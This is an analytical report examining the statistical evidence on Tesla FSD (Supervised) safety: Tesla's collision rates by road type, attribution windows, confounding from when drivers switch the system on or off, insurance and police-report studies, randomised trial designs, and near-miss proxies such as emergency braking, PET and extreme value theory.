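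The October 2026 figures come from a different dataset, which covers a later period and about five times the distance. Tesla does not say that these figures are limited to Hardware 4 cars. The threefold advantage would probably shrink too if Tesla corrected it for road mix, but the size of the reduction can't be calculated from the file.

The reduction is smallest on local access roads, where the estimate is also the least certain of the four relative to its size. The estimate is based on 49 collisions with FSD, and its 95% confidence interval is 21% to 55%. These are residential streets where children play, and FSD users drive only 4% of their miles there.

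Each class also contains very different roads. Koopman points out that some state highways have several times the fatality rate of interstates, so a comparison within a class that mixes the two could still favour FSD if drivers use it mostly on interstates. The file's definition of a highway, a limited-access road that bars pedestrians and cyclists, reduces this problem. But arterials vary a lot, and FSD shows its largest advantage on them.

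### When drivers switch it off

Tesla acknowledges in the file that its fleet figures do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or road complexity, and that these could influence when drivers choose FSD. According to Carrier Management, research shows that drivers often avoid assistance systems in complicated traffic. Their hardest miles then count as manual driving, which makes FSD look better by comparison.

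Such choices could in theory account for the whole remaining advantage. Suppose manual drivers cover 10% of their miles in conditions ten times as dangerous as usual, such as heavy snow, and nobody uses FSD in those conditions. Even if FSD made no difference to safety, the manual collision rate would be 1.9 times the FSD rate (0.9 + 0.1 × 10). This example is extreme, since some people certainly use FSD in bad weather, and it still falls slightly short of a twofold difference. But darkness, difficult junctions and differences between drivers could also contribute.

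The file contains a hint of such an effect. In the first quarter of 2025, manually driven Teslas had 0.24 major collisions per million highway miles, compared with 0.19 in each of the next two quarters. With FSD on, the rate was lowest in the first quarter, at 0.09, followed by 0.12 and 0.11. Drivers may have switched FSD off on snow and ice, or FSD may have performed better than drivers in winter conditions. The difference may also be due to chance, because only 25 collisions occurred with FSD on in that quarter. The manual rate was high again in October, which snow is unlikely to explain.

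Tesla already receives data that could help separate these explanations. It could match each trip with weather records and the time of day, then compare FSD with manual driving on the same stretch of road under similar conditions. Insurance researchers avoid much of the problem by comparing cars that have a system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it.

### Five seconds or thirty

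Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. The company says this allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take control. It also means that a collision still counts if the system switches itself off just before impact.

The federal crash-reporting rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, uses the longer window of 30 seconds. The crashes it covers include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. At 70 mph, a car travels about 510 feet in five seconds and 3,100 feet in thirty.

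Suppose FSD moves into the wrong lane, the driver takes over, and another car hits them seven seconds later while they are trying to return. Tesla would attribute this collision to manual driving, although FSD created the danger. Koopman argues that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to deal with an unexpected hazard. In the takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, about a quarter of the conflicts still under way when the system disengaged lasted more than five seconds. That does not show how many collisions Tesla's five-second window misses, since a conflict can last that long and still end safely.

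A 30-second window, by contrast, would probably make FSD look worse than it is. If a driver switched FSD off at a motorway exit and scraped a wall in a car park 25 seconds later, the crash would count against FSD. NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, so it can collect some irrelevant crashes and sort them out afterwards. A company calculating a collision rate can't do this so easily.

The effect of this choice depends on how many collisions the longer window adds. If it added 300 major collisions to the 1,579, for example, the average distance between them would fall to about 5.0 million miles and the advantage over manual driving to a factor of about 2.5. If it added 30, both figures would barely change. Tesla could settle this by publishing the counts for both windows. The public can't calculate them from NHTSA's reports, because Tesla redacts the details and, as a June letter from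 Senator Markey's office (2026) notes, the order doesn't require manufacturers to report the distance driven.

### The Reuters examination and the replies

Reuters asked eleven traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten said the result was misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation of safety. They objected to the mismatched crash definitions and the difference in vehicle age. Reuters also criticised the five-second window, and noted that Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret and does not submit its analysis for peer review.

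Ten researchers also objected that Tesla was comparing people with people, because a human supervises FSD. This is a sound objection to Tesla's claim that the technology is safer than a human driver. But a safety case for a supervised car needs the collision rate of the driver and automation together, which is what Tesla measures. It would be wrong to use the rate as evidence of how the car would drive without supervision, since it excludes the collisions that drivers prevented.

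Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, Tesla concedes that its assumptions may skew the US average in either direction, but it calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable" and relies mainly on the comparison with its own manually driven cars. It is more careful in the European file, where it calls the results "observational associations" rather than causal estimates. Tesla also says it spent several months checking the collision data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. Such checks can catch duplicate or wrongly attributed collisions, but they don't make the baseline fairer.

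Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* followed on 15 June. Tesla had sent RDW a link to its safety report in November 2024, and in April 2026 it sent Swedish regulators slides with the claim that FSD goes more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver. RDW replied that it runs its own tests and does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. It did not say whether it had assessed the US figures.

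Alvarez (2026) relies heavily on that reply in *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"*. He argues that the Netherlands approved FSD after 18 months of testing, so faults in Tesla's American marketing have little bearing on the approval. This is a fair point about the regulator, but it does not justify the calculation. Alvarez also cites three collisions in about 14 million miles of driving in the Netherlands. With so few collisions, the 95% confidence interval runs from one per 1.6 million miles to one per 23 million, which is too wide to support a strong conclusion.

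Koopman goes further than most critics, saying that Tesla's public report supports no useful conclusions and that a fair comparison might find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. The road-type figures in the European file make the second claim less likely, because FSD had fewer major collisions in all four classes. For FSD to be no safer, manual driving would have to be about twice as hazardous for other reasons, such as weather or the choice of driver. This is possible, but Koopman has not shown it.

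### Why severity bands need separate comparisons

Tesla is right to publish minor and major collisions separately. At the October rates, drivers using FSD had about 5,400 minor collisions and 1,579 major ones. If an update halved the minor collisions and doubled the major ones, the total would fall by about 16%, but far more people would probably be hurt.

In the European file, FSD reduced major collisions less than minor ones on highways (45% against 52%) but more on arterials (69% against 59%). A single figure for all collisions would hide this difference, and it would depend on how often each kind of car records a minor bump.

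The major band includes both a crash in town in which an airbag deploys and everyone walks away, and a fatal crash on a motorway. Waymo uses narrower outcomes. It separately compares its airbag-deployment crashes and its serious-injury crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and adjusts for the roads its cars use. Tesla would find this harder because its customers choose where to drive, but it could still publish crashes with injuries as a separate band.

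Tesla's automatic reporting is most likely to miss the most severe crashes, because they can destroy the equipment that sends the data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla says it received no data. Missing these crashes makes Teslas look better against the US average. It affects the comparison with manually driven Teslas less, since their equipment can be destroyed too.

Tesla publishes no fatality rate for FSD. According to Koopman, Tesla argues that a car's automatic report does not show whether anyone died. He replies that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway, and could check injuries in a sample of claims from its own insurance business. Tesla has nevertheless claimed that FSD could save 32,000 lives a year in the United States. The researchers Reuters interviewed called the figure highly misleading, because it assumes that a Tesla with FSD would replace every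 vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and would be at least seven times safer than each one. It also applies a ratio for airbag collisions to deaths.

Distance is no longer the main obstacle to comparing fatality rates. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 9.48 billion miles would produce about 104 deaths. If the true rate with FSD were half the national rate, Tesla would need about 2.2 billion miles, which its customers drive in about three months, to have an 80% chance of showing a difference at the 5% significance level. If the true rate were only 20% lower, Tesla would need about 17 billion miles, or nearly two years at the current pace.

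A comparison with manually driven Teslas would take longer, because newer cars probably have fewer fatal crashes and Tesla would have to estimate both rates. Breaking the deaths down by road type would take longer still. The baseline should be the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile, to match a count of fatal crashes involving a Tesla, which includes those in which the other car was at fault. The national rate doesn't match because it counts each death once. With the right baseline, and a count of deaths that did not depend on equipment surviving the crash, Tesla could already test whether FSD halves the fatality rate.

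## IIHS and HLDI studies of cars with and without partial automation

Researchers can compare all crashes of cars that have a system, whether or not it was on, with all crashes of similar cars without it. This avoids the bias that arises when drivers switch the system off for hard trips.

IIHS and its partner organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared BMWs and Nissans with and without partial automation, which here means adaptive cruise control plus steering that centres the car in its lane. IIHS (2024) said there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and similar features already prevent. Its president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

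Comparing whole cars also avoids the argument over whether to count crashes five or thirty seconds after the system switches off, because the comparison includes every crash. But people choose which car to buy, and careful drivers may be more willing to pay for the system. Miles driven manually in equipped cars also dilute any effect the system has.

### Insurance claims

HLDI collects claims from insurers that cover about 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers 8.0 million insured vehicle years of BMWs and Minis (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). BMW told HLDI which features each car had, and HLDI estimated how each package changed the frequency of claims, controlling for factors including model year, state, and the driver's age, gender and marital status. The table shows the changes relative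 to cars with none of these features, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Package | Damage to other people's property | Damage to the insured car | Injuries to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and automatic braking | −12.8% (−15.8 to −9.6) | −7.0% (−8.9 to −5.1) | −18.9% (−26.3 to −10.8) |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | −24.7% (−34.8 to −13.0) | −6.7% (−13.6 to +0.7) | −25.9% (−48.8 to +7.1) |
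| The same, plus lane centring and cross-traffic alert | −25.0% (−28.8 to −21.0) | −8.6% (−11.2 to −5.9) | −31.0% (−39.9 to −20.7) |

Adaptive cruise control seems to double the reduction in damage to other people's property, but a better braking system may explain the gain. Cicchino (2024) points out in *Convenience or safety system?* that BMW paired adaptive cruise control with a braking system that used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

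Adding lane centring, which turns cruise control into partial automation, changed the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. The uncertainty is much larger, because cars with cruise control but no lane centring made up less than 1% of the insured years. If the two estimates are treated as independent, adding lane centring could have changed these claims by anything from a 15% reduction to a 16% increase.

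HLDI's study of the 2017–19 Nissan Rogue gave a similar result. Warnings and automatic braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8%, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, reduced them further. Claims don't show what kind of road a crash happened on, and they include many scrapes in car parks that lane centring cannot prevent.

### Police reports

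Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, studied only the crashes that partial automation seemed most likely to prevent, in which the car ran into the one ahead or drifted out of its lane. She used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She estimated the distance driven from odometer readings and controlled for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. For the BMWs, she also controlled for the model and advanced headlights.

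The table compares cars that had partial automation with cars that had only the relevant crash-avoidance features. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

| Car and type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the car ahead | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
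| BMW or Mini, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

On motorways, cars with ProPILOT had about a quarter fewer of these crashes. The reductions were even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works below 37 mph only when the car is following another. Other differences between the cars or their drivers must therefore explain at least part of the result.

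Headlights may be one such difference. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights than Rogues with lane-departure prevention alone, and they had 43% fewer lane departures on motorways after dark. Other IIHS research found that a similar improvement in headlights reduces single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so headlights probably don't explain the whole gap. The people who paid for ProPILOT may also have been safer drivers.

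One rough correction is to assume that the gap on slow roads measures these other differences, and to divide the motorway result by it. For crashes into the car ahead, this gives a ratio of 1.30, or 30% more crashes with ProPILOT. The 95% interval runs from 17% fewer crashes to about twice as many, so the corrected result is compatible with a modest benefit or serious harm.

Even this correction could mislead, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had driven in total but not on which roads. If people who buy ProPILOT do more of their driving on motorways, they will have more crashes on motorways and fewer on slow roads per mile of total driving. The system would then look worse than it is on motorways and better than it is on slow roads. The study provides no convincing evidence of a benefit, as Cicchino says, but it doesn't rule one out.

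### How dilution hides an effect

Suppose a system is on for 20% of a car's miles and halves crash risk while it is on. If those miles would otherwise be as risky as the rest, the car's overall crash risk falls by only 10% (20% × 50%).

The effect is smaller still if drivers use the system mainly on safe roads. In 2021, interstates carried 26% of US traffic but had only 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino. A system that drove half of all interstate miles and halved the crash risk on those miles would prevent 2.5% of all crashes, although it would drive 13% of all miles.

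Small effects take far more data to detect than large ones. A study of two equal fleets needs about 75 crashes in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a halved crash rate at the 5% significance level. It needs about 2,800 crashes to detect a 10% reduction and about 49,000 to detect a 2.5% reduction.

Cicchino reduced the dilution by looking only at relevant crashes on motorways, but drivers may not use the system much even there. In one trial she cites, drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for 8% to 20% of their motorway miles on average, depending on the version. General Motors' Super Cruise was never switched on in 28% of the cars that had it. Dilution is much less of a problem for automatic braking because drivers rarely turn it off. Slides published by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, show that it was on in 93% of the cars that researchers checked at dealerships.

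In the Rogue study, cars with ProPILOT had only 73 motorway crashes into the car ahead, and the 26% reduction was at the threshold of statistical significance. If drivers used ProPILOT for 20% of their motorway miles, even a system that prevented every such crash while it was on would have reduced the total by only about 20%, probably too little for the study to detect. With the same use, a system that doubled the risk while it was on would have raised the total by 20%, also too little to detect reliably.

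The diluted figure is still useful to a regulator because it shows how many crashes a system prevents as people actually use it. A safety case needs both this figure and an estimate of the risk while the system is on.

The BMW and Nissan systems in these studies were early designs that required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and couldn't handle a trip through a city. IIHS accepts that newer systems may be more effective. The results therefore provide little evidence about FSD. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the European road-safety group ETSC, does cite them, but it acknowledges that the systems differ.

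### Newer data from carmakers and an insurer

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and NHTSA. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) links police reports from 16 states with equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Nine carmakers, not including Tesla, supplied the equipment records.

The study considers lane centring only in combination with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance. In 78,607 crashes in which a single car left the road, cars with this combination appeared unusually often on roads with three lanes, or with five or more. PARTS finds this somewhat counterintuitive, because such roads are often the motorways and main roads for which carmakers design lane assistance. The systems may work less well on these roads, or owners of equipped cars may drive on them more. The study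 does not estimate how many crashes the combination prevents.

PARTS also doesn't know whether any system was on at the time of a crash. MITRE, which runs the partnership, had said in *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* that future studies would try to find out.

Earlier PARTS studies used a method that needs no mileage data. They compared cars that hit the one ahead with cars that were hit from behind, since automatic braking should have little effect on whether a car is hit from behind. In the 2026 data for dry roads, 20.6% of the cars that hit another had automatic braking, compared with 38.2% of the cars that were hit. The odds of having automatic braking were therefore 58% lower among the cars that hit another. PARTS estimated in its 2025 study that automatic braking prevents 49% of crashes into the car ahead.

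Applying this method to FSD would be risky. If FSD brakes for no reason, the driver behind may hit the car, and each such crash would add to the comparison group and make FSD look safer.

Lemonade's insurance pricing is more direct evidence of commercial confidence in FSD. In January 2026, the insurer announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual price for miles driven with FSD on, which it would identify using data from the car. The discount started in Arizona and had reached Indiana by June, according to CollisionWeek's *Lemonade Expands Autonomous Car Insurance for Tesla FSD to Indiana* (2026). Lemonade said that Teslas driven with FSD have "far fewer accidents", Carrier Management reports. Most traditional insurers still price Teslas much like other expensive cars, according to Insurance Business' *Your Tesla is a safer driver than you are says insurer*.

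Lemonade's discount shows how much risk the company will accept on FSD, but it doesn't measure how many collisions FSD prevents. Part of the discount would make sense even if FSD prevented none, because drivers use FSD more on highways. In Tesla's European file, this difference in road mix alone makes an FSD mile about a fifth less likely to end in a major collision than a manual mile. Lemonade could provide better evidence by publishing claims for all the miles its Tesla customers drive, before and after they start using FSD.

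### A fairer test of FSD

Tesla argues that comparing FSD with manual driving in its own cars is the most direct and statistically valid method, because the cars belong to the same fleet and report data in the same way. A better study would keep that advantage but assign FSD at random instead of letting drivers choose it. Tesla can do this more easily than most carmakers because it can activate the software remotely in cars that already have the hardware.

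Researchers have already used activation dates to study Autopilot, but owners chose those dates. In 2017, NHTSA calculated that the number of crashes per mile in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes* (2017) called this a perfect before-and-after comparison. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* later disputed the finding. Even with perfect data, other changes, such as better weather or an owner getting used to a new car, can look like effects of the software in a before-and-after comparison.

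HLDI also compared claims for the Tesla Model S before and after Autopilot was activated, CollisionWeek reports. IIHS reports that adding Autopilot reduced claims for damage to the insured car but not other kinds of claims.

In a randomised trial, Tesla would offer a year of free FSD access to a random half of the owners who have the same model and computer but not FSD. Researchers would then compare all crashes in the two groups, including those of owners who ignored the offer. Comparing only the owners who accepted would bring back the bias, because they may differ from those who declined.

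If the offer led owners to use FSD for 20% of their miles, and FSD halved the risk on those miles, the group with the offer would have about 10% fewer crashes. Tesla's manually driven cars have one major collision every 2.03 million miles, so each group would need to drive about 3 billion miles for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 12,000 miles a year per car, that would take about 250,000 cars in each group for a year. The trial would be far too small to detect a 10% reduction in deaths.

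Researchers could estimate the effect on the automated miles by dividing the overall reduction by the share of miles driven with FSD. This assumes that those miles are otherwise as risky as the rest and that the offer affects crashes only through the use of FSD. The division also widens the interval. If 20% of miles were driven with FSD, an overall reduction of 10% (interval 3% to 16%) would become a reduction of 50% (interval roughly 15% to 80%).

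Staggered activation is an alternative if Tesla plans to give everyone access eventually. Tesla would activate FSD for randomly chosen groups a few months apart, and researchers would compare the groups that had it with those still waiting over the same months, so that both drove in the same winter conditions. The comparison would end once the last group had access, so the waiting period would have to be long enough to include later months, when drivers may watch less closely than in the first weeks.

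Tesla could also release updates to cars in random order, so that cars with the new and old versions would be on the road at the same time, with similar drivers. If the new model made fewer errors but its drivers had become less attentive, comparing the two groups' crashes over all miles would show whether the update had made the driver and model together safer or less safe. A large effect might show up within months, but a small one could take longer to detect than the interval between updates.

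### The data such a study needs

Researchers would need data that only Tesla has in full. For each car, they would need to know which group it was in, when FSD became active, its hardware and software versions, its total mileage and, ideally, its mileage on each type of road with FSD on and off.

Crash data should come from police reports, insurance claims and official records of deaths as well as from Tesla, whose own data may miss some of the most serious crashes. A randomised trial would not correct for the missing crashes if FSD changed how often crashes destroy the equipment that reports them.

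These records can be linked. HLDI and Cicchino used each car's identification number to match carmakers' equipment lists to claims, police reports and odometer readings. In PARTS, an independent organisation handles confidential data from competing carmakers. But to keep its members anonymous, PARTS analyses a class of vehicle only if at least three carmakers contribute models to it, so a study of FSD alone would need different rules.

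Even a complete list of crashes is of limited use without mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers crashes of automated cars from several companies but gives a crash rate only for Waymo, because mileage was not available for the others.

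## Tesla's European evidence file: interventions and near-miss proxies

Crashes are so rare that even a large trial of FSD would need about a year to detect a modest effect. Measuring more frequent events could give an answer much sooner, but only if those events predict crashes. Tesla reported several such events to European regulators in the same file as its collision rates by road type. Tesla shared this file, which it calls a dashboard, with all EU member states in April 2026, according to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, and published it on 1 September, ahead of a possible EU vote on the system.

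The table shows the results Tesla publicised most. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features. All the figures come from North America except those for the scenario tests, which Tesla's own trained drivers carried out in Europe.

| Measure | Period in 2025 | Manual driving | With FSD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking, local access roads | January–October | 344 per million miles | 56 per million miles | 84% lower |
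| Hard braking off the highway | June–September | 16.3 per 1,000 miles | 3.1 per 1,000 miles | 81% lower |
| Minor collisions during highway lane changes | October–November | 5.0 per million lane changes | 0.05 per million lane changes | 99% lower |
| Driver fatigue events on highways | Not specified | 1.34 per 1,000 miles | 0.44 per 1,000 miles | 67% lower |
| Scenario tests in six cities | June–November | No comparison | 233,021 tests | 99% passed |

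The largest reductions that Tesla found in North America were in braking. On highways, emergency braking fell by 73% and hard braking by 58%. In emergency braking, the car brakes by itself because it calculates that a collision is imminent. Tesla counts braking as hard when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second squared, or about 11 km/h every second.

### Different fleets, different baselines

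The lane-change comparison has the best baseline in the file. Tesla used only Hardware 4 cars whose owners had FSD enabled, so both groups contain the same kind of car and owner. With FSD on, these cars had eight minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, compared with 528 in 106 million when people drove.

Chance can't explain a gap that wide, but the choice of denominator might explain some of it. If FSD often changes lanes when there is plenty of room, those easy lane changes add to its total and lower its rate. A rate per mile would avoid this. For all minor collisions on highways, which Tesla counts per mile, the reduction was only about half.

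The fatigue figure comes from 1.6 million highway miles with FSD, about 0.1% of the highway miles in the file, and Tesla does not explain how it selected them. A cabin camera is used to detect signs of drowsiness, and the car alerts the driver when it identifies "fatigued driving patterns". Drivers may be less tired when the car steers. But if the detector also uses the driver's steering, it has less data with FSD engaged and would detect fewer tired drivers even if just as many were tired.

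Tesla also treats a lack of warnings as evidence of attention. Its driver monitoring issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD, or 13 million. About 3 million of those followed a prompt to look at the road. Drivers in the other 97.5% were not necessarily attentive. The driver in San Antonio spent most of his last five seconds looking at a screen and received no warning in that time.

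A separate test recorded where Tesla's trained European drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes. Before moving right, 92% of those supervising FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81% of those driving manually. Tesla counted glances at the car's screen, mirrors and side windows as relevant checks. Drivers supervising FSD have more reason to look at the screen because it displays the planned path. Customers may also look around less carefully than trained staff.

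Trained drivers also complicate the European braking figures. Tesla instructs them to intervene as little as possible, then compares their cars with customers' cars driven manually. On local access roads, the test cars triggered emergency braking 37 times in about 54,000 miles, a slightly higher rate than for the customers' cars. The sample is too small to show whether FSD was better or worse there. Tesla says emergency braking was 77% to 97% lower on Europe's other roads, but its table shows a reduction of about 70% on urban collectors.

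The test cars drove about a million miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributes to FSD. At the European collision rates in the file, customers driving manually would have had about one collision, major or minor, over the same distance and mix of roads. A fleet just as safe as those customers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having no collisions. Tesla's claim also excludes any collisions it blamed on something other than FSD, whereas the customers' rates include all collisions.

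### Measuring a near miss

Emergency braking and hard braking record what the car did. Traffic engineers also measure how close two road users came to each other. One such measure is time to collision (TTC), which the Delft experiment also used. For one car following another:

TTC = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

Time to collision (TTC) is defined only while the gap is closing. A car following five metres behind another at a steady 70 mph has no TTC, although it is in danger if the car in front brakes.

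Post-encroachment time (PET) suits road users whose paths cross. It is the time between one leaving the shared area and the other arriving there:

PET = arrival time of the second road user − departure time of the first

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) is 20 metres from the point where a cyclist is about to cross. The cyclist will enter the car's path in 1.5 seconds and leave it in 2.3 seconds. At a steady speed, the car would arrive in 2.0 seconds and hit the cyclist, so the TTC is 2.0 seconds. If the car instead brakes immediately at 2 metres per second squared, it arrives after 2.76 seconds, so the PET is 0.46 seconds. If it braked half a second later, it would arrive only 0.04 seconds after the cyclist had gone.

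This near miss would not count as hard braking in Tesla's file, because the car slowed too gently. Tesla reports neither TTC nor PET, although its cars track the position and speed of other road users and could presumably calculate both.

### Does emergency braking predict collisions?

An indicator is valid if changes in it predict changes in crashes. For a supervised car, this has to hold with the automation on as well as in manual driving, because an indicator that predicts crashes when people drive may not predict them when software does.

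Tesla cites research to support each of its proxies, but almost all of it concerns human drivers. One of the studies found more crashes on bends where more drivers cornered hard. For emergency braking, Tesla cites findings by IIHS and PARTS that cars with the feature run into the car ahead about half as often. Those findings show that emergency braking prevents crashes, but not that a car is safer because it triggers the feature less often.

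The file's data allow a direct check of whether emergency braking predicts collisions equally well with and without FSD. If it did, the number of activations per major collision would be about the same in both modes.

| Road class | Fall in emergency braking with FSD | Activations per major collision, manual | Activations per major collision, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73% | 557 | 263 |
| Arterial | 80% | 383 | 239 |
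| Urban collector | 81% | 304 | 115 |
| Local access | 84% | 344 | 94 |

The ratio of major collisions to emergency-braking events differs between manual driving and FSD by a factor of 1.6 to 3.7. On local access roads, applying the manual ratio to the FSD emergency-braking count would have predicted about 13 major collisions, but there were 49. These roads also had the largest fall in emergency braking but the smallest fall in major collisions, so the fall in emergency braking does not show where FSD reduces major collisions most.

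Figures from European customers since FSD went on sale there show a similar gap. According to the electric-car site EVwire, emergency braking was 13.8 times rarer with FSD than in manual driving, but collisions were only 4.1 times rarer. There were just 12 collisions with FSD, so the true collision ratio could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 8, which is still well below 13.8. Tesla North (2026) reports that in the first eight weeks of Dutch use, emergency braking was 14.9 times rarer with FSD, while collisions off the highway were only 1.6 times rarer, although the collision figure is based on just three collisions with FSD.

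Part of the gap may arise because emergency braking mostly responds to hazards in front of the car, whereas Tesla's collision counts include cars hit from behind or from the side. If FSD sharply reduces frontal collisions but can do little to prevent the others, emergency braking could still be a good indicator of frontal collisions. Tesla could test this by publishing collisions by direction of impact.

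More worryingly, emergency braking may not activate during a silent failure. If it relies on the same cameras as the driving model, glare may hide a vehicle from both systems, and the car could then crash without first recording a near miss.

### How smooth braking breaks a proxy

People brake hard for many reasons besides danger, such as approaching a red light too fast, following too closely or noticing a turning late. Software that plans further ahead can remove most of this braking without getting better at avoiding collisions.

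Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers brake hard 1,000 times in a million miles. In 900 cases they were impatient and braked late for a red light, and in 100 they faced a real hazard, one of which led to a crash. An automated car that never brakes late for a red light but handles real hazards no better would brake hard 100 times over the same distance and still crash once. Hard braking would fall by 90% without any reduction in risk, so applying the old rate of one crash per 1,000 hard stops would underestimate crashes by a factor of ten.

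The results in Tesla's file are less extreme. On highways, hard braking fell by 58%, close to the 45% fall in major collisions. Elsewhere, hard braking fell by 81% and major collisions by about 55%. Hard braking therefore seems to be a fair indicator of safety on highways but to overstate the improvement in towns, where people have more red lights and corners at which to brake late.

An engineer could instead measure how hard the car *needed* to brake. A car travelling at speed v towards a fixed point at distance d must slow at v² ÷ 2d to stop in time. In the cyclist example, the car needed to slow at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop short of the cyclist's path but braked at only 2. Required braking depends on the car's speed and distance, so braking more gently does not lower it.

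The opposite error is also possible, since hard braking is sometimes right. A car that brakes hard for a child gets a higher count than one that fails to see the child. A manufacturer that trained its model to avoid hard braking might lower the count partly by making the car hesitate when it should stop.

Tesla gives many owners a Safety Score that ignores hard braking while FSD is on. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* sets out this exclusion and defines hard braking as more than 0.3 g, almost the same threshold as in the European file. Under the formula in Tesla's *Safety Score*, each mile with FSD counts as a perfect 100, so an owner who scores 80 in manual driving and uses FSD for half of all miles scores 90. A rising score among FSD users is therefore not evidence that the software is safe, though it is reasonable not to blame owners for the software's braking.

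A proxy can also get worse without a detectable rise in collisions. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulated trips by driverless cars across a junction without traffic lights, including 9,661 in which the car's perception was corrupted. Several faults, including missed vehicles and delayed perception, significantly raised the odds of a collision. A fault called linear drift significantly reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. It may still have caused an increase too small to detect, but an engineer who ranked faults by distance alone could have spent time on the wrong one.

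### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Traffic researchers use it to estimate crash rates from near misses, by treating a crash as a near miss in which the margin has shrunk to zero.

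A common version starts with all encounters whose PET is below some threshold u, such as two seconds. The researcher fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far below the threshold they fall. The curve has a scale σ, which describes how spread out the encounters are, and a shape ξ, which describes how quickly the most extreme ones die away. The chance that one of these encounters is a crash is then:

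P(crash) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, this becomes exp(−u/σ). When ξ is negative enough that the bracket reaches zero, the curve ends before the point of a crash, so the estimate is zero.

The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a camera at a junction records 500 encounters a month with a PET below two seconds, and that σ is 0.4 seconds. The method then predicts 3.4 crashes a month if ξ = 0, one every two months if ξ = −0.1, and no crashes ever if ξ = −0.2. A few weeks of data may not be enough to tell these values of ξ apart.

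In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) used PET to estimate right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights and compared the estimates with crash records. At seven junctions, the estimate fell within the confidence interval from the historical crash count. They also calculated that three to six weeks of observation would give about as precise an estimate as four years of crash records. The time saving is impressive, but estimates outside the interval at five of 12 junctions are a poor record for a method that would have to support a safety claim on its own.

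Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are worse versions of the near misses, with the same causes. That is plausible for the human drivers at those junctions, since people misjudge gaps sometimes by a little and sometimes by a lot. But a supervised car might have thousands of mild near misses with cyclists it detected and then hit one it failed to detect, in which case the near misses would contain almost no information about the crash.

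To use the method for FSD, Tesla would need to fit the curve separately for each kind of encounter and each software version, then check the predictions against later collisions. It has enough collisions for this. Its cars had 162 major collisions with FSD on in the ten months the file covers, counting only those on urban collectors.

### Scenario tests as a count of interventions

Tesla's scenario tests also provide the most detailed public record of interventions with FSD. Tesla chose a difficult route of about 28 to 57 km in each of six cities: Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. Its drivers drove these routes 611 times in total. Each junction, crossing, traffic light or similar feature counted as a test. The car failed a test if the driver disengaged FSD because this seemed necessary to stay safe or prevent a traffic violation.

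TecnoAndroid reports that Tesla gave a success rate of about 98% when it announced the file. With more than 230,000 tests, that would mean about 4,600 failures. The published table adds up to 2,267 failures in 233,021 tests, a success rate of 99.0%. The unweighted average of the 24 categories is 98.4%, which may be where the lower figure came from.

Either percentage depends heavily on how many tests the engineers fit into a route. The runs total about 22,900 km, so the car faced a test roughly every 100 metres and failed one about every 10 km. The distance between failures would probably be more informative to a passenger, and it would stay the same if Tesla counted a junction with a traffic light and a crossing as one test instead of three.

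The true distance between interventions could be longer than 10 km, because one intervention might count as a failure in several tests at the same junction. It could also be shorter, because Tesla counted only interventions that occurred within a predefined test. The figure does not apply to ordinary driving, because Tesla picked the routes for their difficulty and its drivers had instructions to hold back from intervening.

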